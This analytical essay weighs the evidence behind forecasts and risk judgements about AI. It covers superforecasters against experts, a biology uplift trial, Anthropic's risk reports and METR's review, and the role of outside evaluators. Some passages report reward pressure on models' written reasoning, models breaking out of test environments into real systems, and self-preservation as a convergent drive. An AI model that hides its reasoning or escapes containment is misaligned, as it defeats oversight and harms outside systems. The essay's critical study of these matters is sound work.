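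These results don't show who is right about the long run, where the groups disagreed much more. On the catastrophic risks examined in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the median superforecaster's estimate was about equal to the 15th to 20th percentile of expert estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 settled questions and estimates of long-term risk, for every kind of risk. Noise may be part of the reason, since 38 questions, several of them near-duplicates, measure an individual's skill only roughly, which can hide a real correlation. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

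### The wet-lab trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

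The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these results before anyone knew them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

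| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts were between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters were almost exactly right about the internet-only group, since 8% of 76 is six people and five succeeded. Their forecast for the other group of participants was poor, though much better than the virologists'. If the true success rate had been 16%, and participants succeeded or failed independently, a result as low as four out of 77 would have occurred less than 1% of the time.

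Parry and colleagues found no difference between the groups that was significant at the usual 0.05 level. Comparing the virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for the language-model forecast and 0.179 for the internet-only one, and comparing superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave 0.239 and 0.727. These tests compare averages, however, and a few extreme answers can hide a real difference between medians, so the researchers also drew repeated random samples from their own data. In more than 75% of these samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The researchers call this ordering robust, which seems too strong when up to a quarter of the samples did not show it.

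The virologists' biggest mistake was about what novices can do without AI. Their median forecasts imply that language models would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling, though the ratio of two medians is only a guide to what individual forecasters expected. The two groups expected similar gains in percentage points, 10 for the virologists and 8 for the superforecasters.

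The trial was too small to show which group was closer on uplift. Success was 0.79 times as common with the models as without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both forecasts. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. That is close to the virologists' figure. So although the virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the worst, they may have had the best forecast of uplift, which matters more for judging a model.

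The high forecasts had some basis. A researcher who helped run the trial writes for METR that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. He adds that people had disagreed strongly about how well novices would do unaided, and that the trial may understate how much models could help more practised users. For example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models identify what was going wrong. The trial also tested only mid-2025 models, and companies launched four newer ones while it was running.

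Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best (ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists) had a median of 0.18%. That is close to the overall median given how widely the answers varied, so knowing who had predicted the trial best was little help in deciding whose outbreak forecast to believe.

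Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 best predictors from 0.18% to 0.10%. The answers also moved closer together, but some of this agreement may be imitation, because the forecasters had by then seen each other's predictions as well as the trial's outcome. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, they raised their median risk estimate only to 0.7%, evidently because they saw laboratory success as just one part of the danger.

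### Better judgement or higher expectations?

Specialists did better on the AI benchmarks, and superforecasters did better on the trial. Perhaps AI specialists understand how fast models improve, while superforecasters understand how experiments tend to turn out. Or specialists may simply expect more to happen in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate whenever a lot does happen.

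| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the four AI results | 24.6% | 9.7% | All four happened | Specialists |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50/kg | $4.50/kg | $7.50/kg | Superforecasters |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 | Superforecasters |
| Novices' success without language models | 30% (virologists) | 8% | 6.6% | Superforecasters |
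| Novices' success with language models | 40% (virologists) | 16% | 5.2% | Superforecasters |

In every row, the specialists expected the more dramatic outcome. They were closer in the one row where events were dramatic and further away in the other four. We would see the same pattern if the two groups had equal skill and differed only in how dramatic an outcome they expected. The higher of two forecasts is closer whenever the outcome is above their midpoint, whether or not the person who made it had any special knowledge.

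If the specialists had known something particular about each of the four AI tests, the gap between their forecasts and the superforecasters' should have varied from test to test. Converted from probabilities to odds, the specialists' forecasts were 2.7, 4.3, 3.1 and 4.0 times as high as the superforecasters' (in the order of the earlier table). A superforecaster who multiplied their own odds by 3.4 each time would have come within five percentage points of the specialists on all four questions. So most of the difference on these questions came from general outlook, but the questions are too few and too similar to prove much.

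The AI specialists' general expectation that language models would improve quickly may have been knowledge they had gained from their work by 2022, and it proved more accurate than the superforecasters' caution. The virologists' higher estimates are harder to defend this way. One guess is that after years of growing cells, they had forgotten how hard it was at first. They did not expect unusually large effects from AI, so a simple version of the rival explanation, that specialists overrate AI in particular, doesn't fit them.

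In 2023, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* preferred superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe to experts', partly because of what it called scant evidence from past forecasts. In one survey about economic development programmes, superforecasters had been better than academics at giving ranges for the effects. The later results on AI benchmarks favour experts, but the trial favours superforecasters. There seems to be little support for giving either group the same weight on every AI question. An organiser who writes seed questions should also include some on which little happened, because a set drawn only from years of rapid progress will favour whoever expects the most progress.

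### The expert panel and the AI 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute is building a larger record through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same panel since June 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people from industry and research staff at policy think tanks, who made up the largest group. The institute does not seem to have published an overall report on the panel's accuracy yet, so only scattered results are available.

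In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts were clearly too low, but the test had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment below the article. The best models at the time of the survey had solved one each, a score of 14% would have meant about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

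The Forecasting Research Institute says that experts and superforecasters on the panel usually give similar forecasts, and that when they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress. But the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the same programming test by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast.

The pattern has at least one exception. When the panel considered how soon AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, the superforecasters seem to have expected faster progress than others did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling them "bullish" on this question, though Good Judgment runs the superforecaster pool and has an interest in the matter.

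AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Matching skilled humans on a benchmark falls short of beating superforecasters, but the trend supports those who expected more progress. Forecasting is the one subject on which superforecasters are the specialists, so this case fits the idea that people expect more to happen in their own field.

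Some of the panel's questions will be settled only by the panellists' own opinions. For one, experts predicted what percentage of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected (discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). As with reciprocal scoring, a good score on such a question will show only that someone can predict other people's opinions.

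The AI 2025 survey makes it harder to claim that forecasters always underestimate AI. The AI Futures Project, a research group, and the website AI Digest collected predictions from 413 people about how AI would change during 2025, and the AI Futures Project published the results in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how prominent AI would become in public opinion. Raising the benchmark forecasts to correct for the usual underestimate would have made them less accurate. The respondents were forecasting at most a year ahead, whereas some people in the tournament forecast three years ahead. Many respondents also already expected rapid progress, and the survey's median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

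In the AI Futures Project's results, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark scores could not distinguish between the two views. This weakens the project's suggestion, an inference it calls naive, that accurate benchmark forecasts mean the world is roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030. The tournament likewise could not distinguish between views on long-term risk.

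Three named members of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. A colleague chose the scoring method and decided how each question had turned out, so he kept his own entry anonymous. The three gained their lead over other forecasters on Cybench, a computer security test on which AI improved faster than the median forecast, and on public opinion, which moved more slowly than the median forecast. Their worst results came from expecting too much progress on two other benchmarks. Someone who expected more change on every question would have lost ground on public opinion, so their success probably reflects some skill.

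This is little evidence for measuring anyone's calibration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, lists the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

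### Familiarity with AI safety terms

With so few settled forecasts, it is tempting to judge experts by how much they know about AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's summary says that only 21% had heard of it, which misstates its own figures.)

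People who knew the term were less likely to think that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. If that were right, an organiser might reasonably give less weight to experts who don't know the vocabulary.

The survey can't support that step, because it didn't measure whether anyone was right. Knowing the term was also only weakly correlated, at 0.23, with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Even this weak correlation may not be due to knowledge. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested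 in the subject were probably more likely to reply. Participants' opinions hardly changed when he had them read short passages, some of which argued that AI is dangerous.

People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. Gaps in vocabulary are common even within machine learning. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization" and 41% of "Markov random fields", terms Field took from university machine learning courses.

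If experts were weighted by their vocabulary, the choice of terms would also decide who got more weight. The respondents who worried most about AI knew more of the safety terms but slightly fewer of the machine learning ones, so a test of safety terms would favour them and a test of machine learning terms would favour the unworried. Neither test would show who makes better predictions. A vocabulary test can show whether someone has met an argument, and so whether they need a briefing before they answer. The trial gives more direct evidence that knowing a subject doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. The virologists surely knew more about laboratory work than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts of the success rates were the worst of the three groups.

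## Developers' judgements of their own systems

A developer can know things about its model that no virologist or forecaster could work out from outside. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that some of its training runs had let a model's written reasoning affect its rewards. This is a fault because it can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals what the model is doing. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's estimates that this happened in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, figures that nobody could have produced by testing the finished models.

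A company that sells access to its models has a financial interest in judging them safe, because a finding of danger can delay a launch, turn customers away and attract regulators. That interest can bias its assessment even if nobody lies. Its staff have to decide which tests to trust, when to stop looking for problems and how to describe a borderline result, and hoping for a particular answer may slightly affect each decision.

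### What interest does to a verdict

Suppose a developer says "safe" of 95% of its safe models and 60% of its unsafe ones, and that a new model has an 80% chance of being safe before the developer gives a verdict. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the table below.) Then

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{"safe"}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60} \approx 86\%,$$

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{"unsafe"}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.40} \approx 33\%.$$

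The developer's statement that the system is safe raises the probability of safety by six percentage points, while a statement that it is unsafe lowers it by 47. The first multiplies the odds of safety by about 1.6, and the second divides them by 8.

Comparing the developer with a neutral judge who has the same evidence shows how much of this comes from self-interest. Suppose the judge calls 10% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones "unsafe". The developer in the example behaves like this judge, except that it withholds half of its warnings.

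| Judge | Says "unsafe" of safe models | Says "unsafe" of unsafe models | Chance of safety after "safe" | Chance of safety after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 80% | 95% | 33% |
| Withholds half its warnings, whatever their strength | 5% | 40% | 86% | 33% |
| Withholds mostly weak warnings | 1% | 40% | 87% | 9% |
| Gains from sounding dangerous | 40% | 90% | 96% | 64% |

The developer's interest makes its "safe" much less useful than a neutral judge's, but its "unsafe" is exactly as useful. This qualifies the common idea that an admission against interest deserves special trust. Such an admission always deserves more weight than the same company's reassurance, but it deserves more weight than a neutral judge's warning only if the company withholds weak warnings more readily than strong ones, as in the third row. That seems likely, since strong evidence is harder to explain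 away and employees are more likely to leak it, but it is an assumption about the company and could be wrong.

### When a warning serves the company

Some warnings serve the developer's own interests. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful, which may impress investors and government customers. A warning can also support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, or give a company a respectable reason to keep its best model away from competitors. A developer with these motives might resemble the one in the last row of the table. Its warnings would lower the probability of safety only from 80% to 64%, but its reassurances would be very informative, because it would rarely give them when a model is unsafe.

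Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" shows how hard it can be to tell which way a developer's interests bias its judgements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model appears to be more powerful than the best one the company sells, and that Anthropic has no plans to release it. thezvi suggests several good reasons for this: the model may be specialised for internal work, it may be too dangerous, or releasing it might help other companies catch up. Only the second is a warning about safety, so the decision not to release is weak evidence of danger.

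A company's admission of its own mistakes is easier to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between Anthropic's models and its contractors. About 50,000 people had access. A company would probably gain nothing by inventing this, so a reader can believe it without knowing anything else about Anthropic's motives.

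A company that admits to some failures may also be withholding others. After the August report, thezvi thought slightly better of Anthropic, having expected mistakes at least as bad and less candour about them. That opinion presumed that the company had not left out the worst. If outsiders give a developer's judgement less weight whenever it confesses to a failure, but don't do the same for developers that stay silent, companies will learn to say nothing. It makes more sense to assume that a silent developer has also had failures until there is some evidence that it hasn't.

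### A staff survey as evidence of low risk

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) contains an unusually well-documented case of a developer judging its own model. One section deals with automated research and development (R&D). The worry is that AI could take over most research work, in AI itself or in fields such as weapons, and speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to this capability. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields and rated the risk of a catastrophe "very low".

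By then Anthropic's tests were of little use. Opus 4.6 had reached or almost reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, and the designer of the tests had chosen 0.6 as the limit below which Anthropic could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. A score above that limit doesn't prove that the model matches one, but it means that Anthropic can no longer use the test to rule this out. Anthropic also tracked the pace of improvement and thought, with low confidence, that it had been fairly steady. Anthropic (2026) had admitted that ruling out this level of ability now took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

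The main remaining evidence was a survey of 16 members of the technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools and supporting software. Staff said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it increased their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

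METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, reports that five of the 16 had at first chosen an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. So 11 people initially gave the reassuring answer and 15 gave it after the follow-up, but Anthropic's report counted 16.

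This kind of follow-up can only move the count in one direction. If five people misread the question and answered too high, some of the other eleven may have misread it and answered too low, but apparently nobody checked. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It classed both the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues.

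Another minor issue was the survey's framing, which would have shown an employee which answer was convenient before they reached the question. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy), and Anthropic told staff in the opening line that it would use their answers to help rule that level in or out. The crucial table had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

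METR had a more serious objection to the choice of answers. The lowest option was "<50%", so the survey would give the same result whether all 16 people believed the chance was 2% or all 16 believed it was 45%. For a risk that could be catastrophic, those are very different beliefs, and a 45% chance would not support calling the risk "very low" or anything close to it. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting staff write any percentage.

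Its remaining significant objections would apply even to a perfect survey:

- METR found it plausible that automation would become dangerous in AI research before other fields, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this.
- AI could speed up research enormously without replacing everybody. Models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger.
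- Earlier experiments had made METR doubt that people can accurately judge what AI does to their own work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

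Anthropic was probably right, but for reasons that its report didn't establish. It deserves only a little credit for that, because a company that called every model's risk "very low" would also have been right. The public use that persuaded METR came after the release, so it couldn't have justified releasing the model. A developer's judgement matters most before release, when the only evidence is the kind that METR found inadequate.

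Anthropic shared the survey questions with METR and answered its queries. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report by stating clearly that one respondent had never answered the question and by restoring the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in tools. METR wrote an updated review that assumes these corrections, but it recommends the original review. As of 26 May, the public log of changes to Anthropic's safety policy did not mention a revised report, although a revision might not appear there. The corrections would make the description of the survey accurate but would not fix the survey's main weaknesses.

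The company has since added other evidence. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview again included a staff survey, alongside examples of the model's shortcomings. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic was also using a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test improves on asking for opinions, but the 85% figure is still the company's own judgement. When a model passed a similar limit in February, Anthropic responded by relying more on other evidence, and its conclusion did not change.

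### How well people judge their own speed

METR's doubt about calibration comes from a randomised trial it ran. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large software projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

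On those figures, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the programmers remembered it taking 80. They had just done the work themselves and had nothing obvious to gain from a wrong answer. The error is large enough to make any self-reported gain hard to interpret. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their median gain of 100% would be about 34%. There is no particular reason to expect exactly the same factor with different people and a much better model, but the calculation gives an idea of how large the error in a self-reported gain could be.

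The programmers overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, they will overestimate how much Opus 4.6 can do, and the risk from automated research will be lower than their answers imply. The trial therefore doesn't support the suspicion that staff understated the model's abilities to suit the company, but it does support METR's narrower point that people can use a tool all day and still be badly wrong about its effect. They may be even worse at judging what the tool could do after three months of improvements that nobody has made yet.

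METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported different results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten programmers from the original trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI would presumably have helped most on those tasks. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore probably out of date. The follow-up doesn't reliably show whether programmers have become better judges of their own speed.

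### Confidence in isolation measures

Most of a developer's safety judgements are never clearly tested, but some about containment have been. When companies run hacking tests with a model's protections switched off, they rely on the test environment to keep it away from real computers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfigured environment run by another company. A letter from a member of the US Congress stresses that the break-ins happened without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). At OpenAI, containment failures led to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

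In an incident that AISI reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Anthropic's model access to the internet. What the model did with that access is evidence about its behaviour, but the incident doesn't belong on this list because it didn't test anyone's confidence that an environment was isolated.

Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing old test runs, 141,006 of them according to a later letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Its judgement should be scored by environment rather than by run, because somebody decides once for each environment that it is isolated. One faulty setting can leave thousands of runs exposed, and whether a break-in follows depends on what the model happens to try. The low rate of three in 141,006 therefore doesn't measure how reliable Anthropic's judgement was. Nobody outside the company knows how many times it judged an environment to be isolated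 and was right.

How much a wrong safety claim should lower trust in a developer depends heavily on how many such claims the developer has made. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer's claims that an environment is isolated are wrong 1% of the time, an overconfident developer's are wrong 20% of the time, and a given developer has an 80% chance of being careful. If its only claim was wrong, the chance that it is careful drops to 17%. If one of its ten claims was wrong, the chance is 58%. Outsiders mostly hear about the failures, so they are likely to judge developers too harshly unless companies also publish how many environments they have checked and found secure.

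Even so, other parts of the August report support the same conclusion. Anthropic says it believed it had removed almost every route by which written reasoning could affect rewards in training, and then found more. Filters meant to keep certain unwanted transcripts out of the training data were set up wrongly for several generations of models before anyone noticed. The February report rated the risk from known biological weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because of real-time classifiers that were not running on the contractors' conversations at the time. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively revised that rating after the gap was discovered, and thezvi gives the new rating as "low".

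In each of these cases Anthropic had full access to its own systems, but somebody assumed that a safeguard was working and didn't check. Self-interest may have played a part, since developers feel less urgency to look for bad news, but ordinary oversights are enough to explain the failures. These cases are a good reason to give less weight to a developer's statement that its protections are switched on and correctly configured, unless the developer can point to a recent check. They have little bearing on whether it can measure what a model can do.

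Developers' judgements of risk would be easier to check against events if they gave probabilities. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary of the alignment risk from its Mythos 5 model from "low" to "very low". Seven weeks later, Axios reported, it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low", citing recent security incidents. Without a definition of either term, nobody can tell how large that change was or whether events have supported it. Readers can't always tell whether a rating has changed at all. According to rud.is, the risk from automated research stayed at "low" in August, but the February report had called it "very low" in its summary and "low" in one passage of the main text.

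### Sponsored research in medicine

AI has few settled cases, but the drug industry has many. Drug companies pay for studies of their own products, and other researchers have often studied similar products without company money. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, gathered 75 papers that had compared the two kinds of study for drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as the others, and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions were also less likely to match their results.

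Poor technique does not seem to be the reason. Sponsored studies did about as well as the rest on standard checks, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better at keeping patients and staff from knowing who had received which treatment. That leaves choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of the old one or not publishing a disappointing trial. Part of the difference may also be innocent, as with Goldman's cancer drugs, if companies test only their more promising products. An AI developer has the same opportunities because it chooses the tests, the passing score and what to publish. Those choices could favour its system even if an outsider checked every calculation in its report and found no mistake.

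The figure of 1.34 isn't enough to set a discount for sponsored findings, because the right discount also depends on whether the extra favourable conclusions are about drugs that work. Suppose half of all drugs work, and that independent studies reach a favourable conclusion for 70% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't (these figures are again invented). A favourable conclusion then has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If sponsorship makes favourable conclusions 1.34 times as common for both kinds of drug, the ratio stays at 2.3 and no discount is needed. If the same overall increase comes entirely from drugs that don't work, the ratio falls to 1.1, and a sponsored study's favourable conclusion is almost no evidence that the drug works.

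The effect may be larger in AI. A drug company usually has to register its trials in advance and show its data to a regulator that can refuse approval. Anthropic designed its own survey, chose whom to ask and decided how to summarise the answers, and METR's review came after the model was already on sale. But a drug company nearly always wants the same result, while an AI company may be pleased to find that its model is alarmingly capable.

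The bigger limitation is that the Cochrane review's strongest results are about whether treatments work. Harms are closer to the subject of an AI safety assessment, but the reviewers could combine only four papers on them. Sponsored studies reported favourable harms results 1.37 times as often as other studies, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could be in either direction.

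## External evaluators and the independence of their findings

An outside evaluator has no product to launch, so its judgment that a model is safe should carry more weight than the developer's. How much more depends on the evaluator's expertise in testing such models, its independence from the company, its access to the system and its freedom to publish.

### How one weak condition limits the others

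Suppose a model has a serious flaw. The public will learn of it from an evaluator only if the evaluator can look in the right place, recognises the flaw, is willing to report it and is free to publish. If each of these has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the flaw becomes public with probability $0.9^4$, or 66%. (Numbers in this section without a named source are invented.) If the company shows the evaluator so little that the chance of looking in the right place falls to 30%, the probability of disclosure drops to 22%. Even with perfect expertise, independence and freedom to publish, it would be only 30%.

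If an evaluator never raises a false alarm, the likelihood ratio of a clean report is one divided by the chance that a flaw stays hidden. The last column below is calculated from even prior odds.

| Access | Other three conditions | Chance that a flaw becomes public | Likelihood ratio of a clean report | Chance of safety after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% each | 66% | 2.9 | 74% |
| 30% | 90% each | 22% | 1.3 | 56% |
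| 30% | 100% each | 30% | 1.4 | 59% |

The arithmetic is the same whichever condition is weak, but readers can allow for some weaknesses more easily than others. An evaluator with little access can say so, and readers can then apply its verdict only to the parts it examined. To do this, the evaluator must be free to publish and to describe what the company withheld. Poor expertise is harder to disclose, because an evaluator that misses a kind of flaw often doesn't know that kind exists.

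Even the best evaluators work with immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test's specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators often get limited use of the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. The timing of access matters too. *Our blog*, from Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI systems deceive people, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.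 Apollo does the kind of work it is recommending here, but its argument doesn't depend on anyone trusting Apollo, because a test in the week before launch can't prevent harm that a model does during training.

Independence depends partly on money. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for assessing risks, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and free use of them. METR can therefore lose a company's goodwill without losing its income, but it would then have much less to evaluate. Apollo Research bars employees with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. This rule applies to individuals, so it can't remove any interest the organisation itself has in being invited back.

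### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, however competent its staff are.

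The arrangement with METR is much stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

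METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after that review.

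These terms came out of negotiation. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. METR has continued to publish, and its *Updates* lists reviews of two sections of the August risk report, one on misalignment (20 October) and one on automated research (5 November).

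### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

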